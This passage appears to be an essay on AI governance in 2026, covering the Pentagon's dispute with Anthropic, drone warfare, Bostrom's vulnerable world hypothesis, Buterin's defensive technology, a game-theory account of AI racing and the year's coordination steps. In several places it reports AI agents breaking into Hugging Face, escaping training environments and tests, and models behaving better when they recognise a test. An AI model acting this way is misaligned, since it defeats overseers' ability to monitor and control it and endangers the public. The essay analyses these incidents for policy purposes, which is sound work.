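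The Pentagon hasn't softened its position on Anthropic. On 20 November Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering, told CNBC that the company was "definitely" a supply chain risk because its terms ban uses such as battlefield management and weapons development. That ban is much wider than the two limits Anthropic has defended in public. Michael also said the Pentagon wasn't currently using Claude for war activities, which doesn't contradict the reports that it did so earlier in the year.

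Michael's democratic argument is reasonable. Voters elect a government to run the armed forces, and nobody elected Anthropic. A company that can veto a military operation has a good deal of power, and one with hidden political aims could abuse it. But the two uses Anthropic refused are among the most useful to anyone who wants to rule without much human cooperation, and under "all lawful uses" the government's own lawyers would largely decide what is lawful. Amodei has called for new laws, or even a constitutional amendment, to protect citizens from AI surveillance. Either would protect them better than a contract clause, which a supplier can agree to drop.

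The dispute also reveals a problem with the remedies Davidson and his colleagues propose. They want AI that refuses to help with a coup, but the court treated an AI's ability to refuse as a legitimate security concern. They also want governments to buy from several suppliers, so that no single developer can take over the armed forces through a hidden loyalty. But having more suppliers makes it easier for a government to replace one that objects. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement within about a day of Hegseth's announcement.

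### Cheap drones and weaker armies

Cheap drones give weaker sides some of the power that once required an air force. On 1 June 2025 Ukraine attacked several Russian air bases with 117 small drones smuggled into Russia in lorries. Ukraine said it had hit 41 aircraft. American officials told Reuters that about 20 were hit and 10 destroyed. Even that was a large loss, and the drones cost very little by comparison.

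AI makes small drones more effective because they can keep flying towards a target after jamming cuts off the pilot. Kateryna Bondar, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reported in 2025 that this kind of guidance raises the hit rate from 10 to 20 percent to about 70 to 80 percent. If a $500 drone hits 15 percent of the time, each hit costs about $3,300. If guidance added $100 to the price and raised the hit rate to 75 percent, each hit would cost $800.

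The stronger side can buy drones too. In July 2025 Russia launched more than 6,000 long-range drones at Ukraine. In Myanmar, rebels used cheap drones to help overrun army bases in late 2023. The army then bought large numbers of drones and jammers, many of them from China, and won back some of the territory. New weapons can help the weaker side for a year or two, until the richer side buys more of them.

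Drones can also spread force between armies while concentrating it within each one. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, said that each of the 117 drones had its own operator. Any operator could have refused, whereas one commander could have launched all the drones if they had flown themselves. Military spending has become less concentrated among countries, but that would do little for citizens whose leader no longer needed many soldiers.

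### Bostrom's urn

The philosopher Nick Bostrom considers an extreme case of the spread of force in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls so far have been white (useful) or grey (useful but also harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

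Bostrom's main example is an imagined history in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb at home. He thinks civilisation would have collapsed, since some people would have used one. In reality, nuclear weapons need rare materials and huge factories, so only states have built them. But nobody knew they would need these before physicists worked it out.

Nick Bostrom argues that if technology keeps advancing, people will at some point gain capabilities that make devastation extremely likely, unless they leave what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop small groups from committing crimes, countries can't reliably solve shared problems, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would cause mass destruction even if it badly harmed them too.

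Suppose ten million people gain the means to cause a catastrophe, and one in a million wants to. If each of those ten people has a 1 percent chance of succeeding in any year, the chance of at least one catastrophe in ten years is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 percent. If the police catch nine of the ten, the chance is still almost 10 percent. Ordinary policing is designed to keep crime low, which isn't enough when a single crime would be a disaster.

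Nobody knows whether the urn contains a black ball. Bostrom calls his idea a hypothesis, and our survival so far can't settle it, because we probably wouldn't have survived drawing one.

Whether AI brings such a ball closer depends partly on how much it helps people without training. A randomised trial published in 2026 found that novices with access to mid-2025 AI models were not significantly more successful at laboratory biology tasks than those with only the internet. That is reassuring about those models, but newer ones are more capable, and nobody appears to have published a similar trial of them. In a later policy essay, Amodei wrote that biological risks may soon follow and that policy is at least a year behind the technology.

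Amodei thinks the best objection to such fears is that people who want to kill many strangers are mostly too disturbed to carry out a long, careful plan, even with help. Mowshowitz broadly agrees, but points out that the damage from such attacks varies enormously, so the first successful attack could do more damage than all earlier attempts combined. A long period without attacks is therefore only weak evidence of safety.

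### When one danger's cure feeds the other

Bostrom considers what it would take to catch nearly everyone who might use a black ball. He imagines a "high-tech panopticon" in which each person wears a device with cameras and microphones, AI checks the recordings, and officers step in when something looks dangerous. He calculates that if the cost fell to about $140 per person a year, governments could watch the whole world for less than 1 percent of its output. He doesn't recommend building it now, and he says it could help a tyrant. Whoever ran it would have more power over people than any ruler has ever had, even if no black ball ever appeared.

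Less extreme measures create smaller versions of the same problem.

| Measure | Danger it reduces | Who gains power |
|---|---|---|
| Ban the publication of the most capable open-weight models | Small groups running dangerous systems without safeguards | The few companies that can still offer such models |
| Make AI companies watch for dangerous users | Attackers who need a chatbot's help | The companies, and any government that can demand their records |
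| Stop selling advanced chips to rival states | Autocracies with the best AI | The countries that control the supply of chips |
| Publish the weights of every model | A few people keeping the best AI to themselves | Everyone, including attackers |

The first three measures reduce the danger of attacks by giving a few organisations more control, while publishing every model takes control away from them but makes attacks easier. People tend to choose between these approaches according to which danger they fear more. Bostrom worries most about a destructive act that nobody can stop, while Davidson and his colleagues worry about an irreversible seizure of power. Jonas's rule of trusting the worse forecast doesn't settle the choice, because both outcomes would be irreversible.

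Some measures barely involve this conflict. Mowshowitz cites a study by MIT researchers in which 36 of 38 companies that make DNA to order filled a test order that should have raised an alarm. A law requiring those companies to check their orders would make attacks harder and would give the government very little power over anyone else.

### Buterin's defensive technology

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, wants to find more measures like that one. In *My techno-optimism* (2023) he argues that people should speed up technologies that help defence more than attack. His example is Switzerland, whose mountains made it hard to conquer and helped its people govern themselves for centuries. Where defence is easy, people can stay safe without relying on a powerful protector who could turn on them.

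His examples include encryption, software mathematically proved free of certain flaws, cleaner indoor air and faster vaccines. Cleaner air could help against any airborne disease, whether or not someone released it deliberately. Suppose each infected person infects three others. If air filters cut transmission by 40 percent, quick tests by 30 percent and masks by 25 percent, the number falls to 3 × 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.75, or about 0.95. Below 1, the outbreak shrinks, without anyone having to monitor laboratories. But if each person infects six others, the same measures only reduce the number to about 1.9, and the disease keeps spreading.

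Few technologies help only the defender, which is a weak point in Buterin's plan. Michael told CNBC in May that Anthropic's Mythos model was especially good at "finding cyber vulnerabilities and patching them". Attackers want to find the same flaws. A software company can fix a flaw in a day, but a hospital that installs the fix three months later is exposed until then. Missile defence can also help an aggressor, because a country that can stop retaliation has less reason to fear starting a war.

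Somebody also has to pay for clean air. A school gains little from being the only building in a city with clean air, so most schools won't buy the equipment unless governments require it or pay for it. Companies that sell attack drones have armies as customers, but nobody spends on that scale to filter the air in classrooms. Buterin's plan needs governments to change what is profitable, which they are bad at, according to the amplifier argument.

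Defensive technology also protects people better than nature. Encryption helps a dissident hide from the police, but it also helps a fishing company hide its catch from inspectors. A forest can't defend itself, so somebody has to be able to see and stop the people cutting it down. If a government becomes less able to watch people, it may also become less able to protect ecosystems from them.

In a follow-up essay in January 2025, Buterin accepted that powerful AI might arrive before the defences are ready. He would start by making people legally liable for the harm their AI does. If that wasn't enough, he would want governments to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two.

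Under one proposal, large AI chips would need fresh permission every week from three international bodies. Nobody could permit one chip without permitting them all, so whoever controlled the system could slow everyone down but could not favour anyone. This addresses part of the problem of concentrated power, but the three bodies would still have power over the whole industry, and governments would have to agree to create them. The system also couldn't control chips already installed without the permission requirement, so it would work only once most of those had worn out or been replaced.

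## Can restraint grow as fast as capability?

Buterin's chip permits would slow everyone equally, but each government and company would do best if all the others signed up and it didn't. In Amodei's version of the amplifier argument, harm grows unless restraint grows in time, and that depends on whether governments and companies can get past this problem.

### Two companies in a race

Suppose two AI companies, A and B, can each hold back or race. The table shows what each outcome is worth to them.

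| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3 each | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| **A races** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | 2 each |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. A therefore races whatever it expects B to do, and B reasons the same way. They end up with 2 each, although each would get 3 if both held back. Game theorists call this two-player multipolar trap the prisoner's dilemma.

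Inspection can change the result. Suppose an inspector has probability *q* of catching a company that races alone, and the penalty lowers the company's payoff by *F*. Racing alone is then worth 4 − *qF* on average. Holding back is at least as good if *qF* is 1 or more, so if *F* is 2, the inspector has to catch at least half of the companies that race alone.

A penalty that applies only to lone racers won't end a race that has already started, because a company that stops first still gets 1 instead of 2. If the penalty applies to every racer, a company racing against a rival gets 2 − *qF*, so it does better to stop once *qF* is above 1.

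Real inspectors also punish some honest companies by mistake, which makes holding back worth less. If they do this one time in ten and *F* is 2, they have to catch 60 percent of the cheats instead of 50. One company may also gain more than others from racing alone, perhaps because it is behind and desperate. If racing alone is worth 6 to that company, *qF* has to be at least 3, and a penalty of 2 won't deter it even if inspectors catch every cheat.

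Agreements also get weaker as more parties join. Suppose each party has a 5 percent chance of breaking the agreement for its own reasons, such as a change of leader. The chance that everyone keeps it is about 90 percent with two parties, but only about 60 percent with ten.

Rivals usually meet again, which makes restraint easier because each can threaten to race permanently if the other cheats. A company that cheats then gains 1 now and loses 1 in every later round, so cheating brings no net gain if each company values the next round at least half as much as the present one. This threat can maintain restraint without an inspector, but not if a company expects one round of racing to put it permanently ahead.

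The game also includes only the players' own gains and losses. Two AI companies might both benefit from a race that harms other people, and then neither would want an inspector.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes a way to reward restraint that he calls the "Race to the Top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few such messages. In the game, if a reputation for care is worth at least 1 to a company, holding back is worthwhile even while its rival races. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic is also racing towards superintelligence, which pushes its rivals to do the same. He thinks the safety standards at Anthropic's "top" are still far too low to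 justify this.

### Missiles, germs and carbon

In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By the middle of 1991 they had destroyed 2,692. Inspectors from each country watched the destruction, visited bases at short notice, and for 13 years stood at the gates of one of the other side's missile plants. The inspections ended in 2001. The United States later accused Russia of testing a banned missile from 2008 onwards. Russia denied this, and the United States left the treaty in 2019.

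The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then built a secret weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed infected meat, and Russia admitted the truth only in 1992. Diplomats spent years drafting inspection rules, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, partly because it thought inspectors could miss real weapons work while exposing companies' secrets.

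AI has something in common with both. A large data centre is about as easy to find as a missile base. It is visible from space and can use as much electricity as a city. But outsiders can't see what its computers are doing, just as a tank that grows bacteria for vaccines looks much like one that grows them for weapons, so an AI inspector would have to work inside the company.

Greenhouse gas emissions are easier to detect than to restrain. Scientists have measured carbon dioxide in the air continuously since 1958, and most governments report their emissions, but hardly anyone faces a penalty for emitting too much. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 required rich countries that missed their targets to make up the shortfall, plus 30 percent, in the next period. Canada was far above its target, so it gave notice in 2011 and withdrew without making up the shortfall. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015,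 each country sets its own target and faces no penalty for missing it. Yearly carbon dioxide emissions from energy have grown from about 22 billion tonnes in 1992, when governments signed the first climate treaty, to about 38 billion.

Most of the progress on climate has come from making cheating less attractive. Solar panels became roughly 90 percent cheaper during the 2010s, so a country now gives up much less by not building a coal plant. Governments created much of the early demand for the panels, as they did for substitutes for CFCs.

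### What companies and governments did in 2026

The table lists the main steps taken in 2026 to slow or control the development of AI, and one step back.

| Date | Step | Binding? | Checked by outsiders? | Cost to the party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Anthropic weakens its promise to pause | No, it was the company's own policy | No | None, since it removed a possible cost |
| July | AI company employees call for a slower pace | No | Nothing to check | None to the companies |
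| August | OpenAI and Anthropic pause some training | No | No published check | A few weeks of some work |
| 12 September | Amodei proposes "pacing", and rivals agree | No | Anthropic has let evaluators in | Small so far |
| September | OpenAI pauses its most capable models | No | No published check | "Real", according to OpenAI |
| 25 September | US–China channel for AI incidents | Political promise | No | Almost none |
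| 29 September | White House accord | No | Promised | Little so far |
| 19 November | US and China agree to keep humans in military decisions | Political promise | No | None visible |
| 30 November | Anthropic announces a delay to its next model | No | Its evaluators could check | At least six weeks |
| From 2 August | EU enforces its rules on AI models | Yes | Partly | Fines of up to 3 percent of turnover, none so far |

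These steps are mainly about hacking, weapons and loss of control. Apart from the EU's requirement that developers document how much energy their models use, they have almost nothing to do with ecosystems. A company can still use AI to find more oil or fish just as it could in January, so even perfect compliance would leave much of what worries Lent and Schmachtenberger unaddressed.

### February to August

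Anthropic had promised since 2023 to pause development if it couldn't make a model safe enough. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) that under its new policy the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. In the game, Anthropic was refusing to be the company that gets 1 while its rival gets 4. That is a reasonable choice for a company that thinks its rivals will race, but it also shows how little we can rely on a company's promise to itself once keeping it would put the company at a disadvantage.

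The phrase "pacing the frontier" comes from an open letter by employees of the leading AI companies. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies signed a call of this kind in July. The employees could put pressure on the companies, which need them, but couldn't commit the companies to anything.

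In August, OpenAI and Anthropic slowed some of their work. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, as it later wrote in *Path to Astra*. Anthropic wrote on 31 August that it had stopped outside tests of its models' hacking skills and paused some riskier training for several weeks.

Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the moment to a yellow flag in motor racing, when drivers must slow down and can't overtake. He noted that the comparison is imperfect because AI companies had no formal agreement. The White House was planning to vet the most advanced models before release, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had proposed an industry body to test them.

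### September's essay and the rivals' replies

In January Amodei had ruled out substantially slowing AI development. On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly. He said he had changed his mind because AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors and because the attack on Hugging Face had frightened him. He thought a similar swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

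Amodei also said he hadn't supported calls for a pause in 2023 because models were then too weak to deceive people or act on their own, so researchers would have learned little from them. He compared studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now thinks an extra year or two of research on today's models could greatly reduce the danger.

His plan has three steps:

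1. Companies give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, much as some bank supervisors work inside banks.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

The first step is the most useful for escaping the trap, because evaluators inside a company could raise the chance of catching cheating. Anthropic immediately committed to this step.

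*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI companies all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Altman promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators. Three days later, Mark Zuckerberg implied that the whole industry didn't need to slow down, though he said Meta had delayed one of its models over safety concerns.

AI companies that agree to slow down together could be breaking competition law, which forbids rivals from jointly limiting what they produce because that usually hurts customers. The Ukrainian news site UA.News reports in *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展* that OpenAI asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be lawful. Amodei accepts that some kinds of coordination need government support. Until companies get that support, they can mostly only slow down one at a time, which puts any company that does so at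 a disadvantage.

Later in September, OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models after one of its agents escaped the closed environment in which it was being trained. OpenAI says the pause came "at a real competitive cost". Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, also reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of its next model. These steps probably cost the company more than anything else in the table, and they are good evidence that a company will sometimes accept a loss. But OpenAI acted after an escape, so they are weaker evidence that a company would accept a loss to prevent a first accident.

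On 29 September Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, but a company that breaks it faces no legal penalty. The Associated Press reported that Trump said the companies were agreeing to "self-police".

### Washington and Beijing

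On 25 September the United States and China announced regular talks and a channel for reporting AI incidents. They did not agree on a name for the talks, which the White House called a "Super Intelligence" dialogue and the Chinese government called an "AI" dialogue (ChinaTechNews.com, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

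A hotline between Washington and Beijing could reduce false alarms, though it wouldn't catch or punish anyone. Suppose American AI agents broke into a Chinese power company during a test that went wrong. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, writes that it is unclear how Washington would convince Beijing that the attack wasn't deliberate. For a hotline to help, the two governments would have to agree on what counts as an incident and who answers the call.

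A hotline would also help only if the US and China answered it. China suspended a military hotline in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then US House Speaker, visited Taiwan. The two countries agreed to restore it in November 2023 but have used it little since, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. The next AI incident could well happen during a similar dispute.

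Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the next day that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans* (2026) quotes him as applying this first to "any military decisions" and then to "major" operations. The difference matters because an army could let drones choose thousands of individual targets within one major operation that a general had approved. Bessent didn't mention any way to check compliance. In the same week, the American government tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips.

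### Brussels

The European Union is the only party in the table with legal powers over the companies that make the best models. Since 2 August the European Commission has been able to inspect models, restrict access to them, and fine their makers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The Commission's AI Office sent companies its first formal questions on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

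On 6 November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for details of the incidents in which their agents had escaped from tests. Companies have to report serious incidents, and Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said they had. But she told reporters that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press, and that companies sometimes don't know what their agents are doing, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). A regulator that depends on company reports can't find out about incidents the companies have missed.

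The EU could open formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI in December or January, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. The companies may argue that the agents escaped during tests and that the law exempts research. Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, so a fine could start a wider dispute.

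Three percent of a year's turnover is about eleven days' revenue. If a company expects to gain more than that by breaking the rules, a fine alone won't stop it, even if the Commission is certain to find out. Losing access to the European market would be a much bigger threat.

The EU has also delayed its rules for "high-risk" uses such as hiring, credit scoring and policing until December 2027, and those for products such as medical devices until August 2028. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities. But on 2 December the EU banned AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent, with fines of up to 7 percent of turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). Lawmakers find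 it easier to restrain a narrow use with obvious victims than a technology that many businesses want.

### Six weeks in November

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off the first stage of training its next model from November until at least January. He said no incident had prompted the delay, and in that respect it is better evidence of restraint than the earlier pauses. Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and plans to move more than 100 others. After training each model that advances the frontier, it will also wait 14 days before using that model for research on more capable ones (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*).

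Anthropic has said that the length of task its models can complete doubles roughly every four months. At that pace, task length would grow by about 27 percent in six weeks and about 8 percent in 14 days. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, more than four times as long as the wait Anthropic has chosen for itself. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he calls the company's measures experiments, not permanent commitments. Smaller research projects also continue during the delay and will make up for some of the lost time.

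It isn't clear that the delay hurt Anthropic. Its shares rose 16 percent that day, though a broker also recommended them and the company joined a major share index. Semafor's Reed Albergotti argues that a slower race would suit AI companies, because each new model costs far more than the last. If he is right, the leading companies may not be in a trap. Slowing down would then be easy for them but might not help the public much, since they could use new rules to keep out smaller rivals. Amodei says his proposed law should cover only companies at or near the frontier, but he leaves it to a regulator to decide which companies qualify.

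Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published their own proposal a few hours later. They want limits on how far AI can surpass people, which could loosen as safety methods improve. A company would have to show that it has enough safeguards before passing each threshold. To track progress they favour "perplexity", a measure of how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the next two words of a text probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, their average (the square root of their product) is 1/4, and the perplexity is the inverse, 4. Better models have lower perplexity.

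OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that companies calculate perplexity differently, so their scores are hard to compare. Perplexity also mostly reflects the first stage of training. The persuasion experiments showed that later training can make two models of about the same size differ considerably in ability, so a limit on perplexity could miss such gains.

Constantin points out that OpenAI doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. In the game, this leaves *q* and *F* unspecified. OpenAI does describe the trap accurately. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI says it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow similar standards. Amodei's proposal is more complete because it would give regulators the power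 to block dangerous models.

### Can anyone measure wisdom?

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello while an army cuts down his forest. Schmachtenberger claims more generally that wisdom lags behind power.

Nobody can measure wisdom directly, but historians can measure how long people took to act on a warning. Chemists warned about CFCs in 1974, and governments agreed to limit them 13 years later. The United States took about half a century to act on warnings about leaded petrol. Sometimes people show restraint before anyone is hurt. In 1974 a group of biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues to stop certain gene-splicing experiments until they understood the risks. The following year they agreed on safety rules at a meeting in Asilomar, California, and in 1976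 the American government made similar rules a condition of its research grants. Few laboratories could do the work, and most needed the grants. AI companies mostly spend private money, so governments can't control them in the same way.

Listing delays also means treating every restriction as wise. Germany closed its last nuclear power stations in 2023 while it was still burning coal, which many energy researchers consider a mistake. A fair measure would count cases of excessive caution too, but people disagree about which cases those are.

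Delay also matters more when the dangerous activity grows quickly. World production of the two main CFCs was about the same in 1987 as in 1974, so the problem wasn't growing much faster after the 13-year wait. If the Commission opens its case against OpenAI in December, about five months will have passed since the attack on Hugging Face. That is fast for a regulator, but if the length of tasks AI can handle doubles every four months, those tasks will be about 2.4 times as long by then. Narayanan and Kapoor's point about slow adoption is little comfort here, because the attack on Hugging Face didn't depend on any business adopting the agents.

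### Could AI help people notice sooner?

AI could help most with detection. The agents in the Hugging Face attack exchanged over 70,000 messages, according to METR. Reading them at one a minute would take a person about 29 working weeks, while software could pick out the suspicious ones in minutes. This would help address Virkkunen's complaint that companies don't always know what their agents are doing.

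But OpenAI says its models have become harder to monitor as they have become more capable. Clark also worries that a model that recognises a test may behave better during it. Better AI could therefore improve an inspector's software while making the systems it inspects harder to understand, and nobody knows which effect will be larger.

AI might also speed up the writing of rules. One reason for the EU's postponement was late technical standards, and language models are good at drafting and comparing documents. The other reason was that countries were slow to set up enforcement authorities, which requires budgets, staff and a political decision.

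Better detection also has a limit. In the game, the gain from racing alone is 1, so with a penalty of 2 an inspector has to catch half of the cheats. If AI becomes more valuable and the gain rises to 2, the inspector has to catch all of them. If the gain goes above 2, even perfect detection won't deter cheating, and governments have to raise the penalty.

The EU sets its maximum fines as a share of turnover, so they rise with a company's revenue without a new law. Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew about twelvefold in a year, and the largest fine it could face is growing at a similar rate. But the value of winning the AI race could grow faster than revenue, and the Commission has yet to fine either company.
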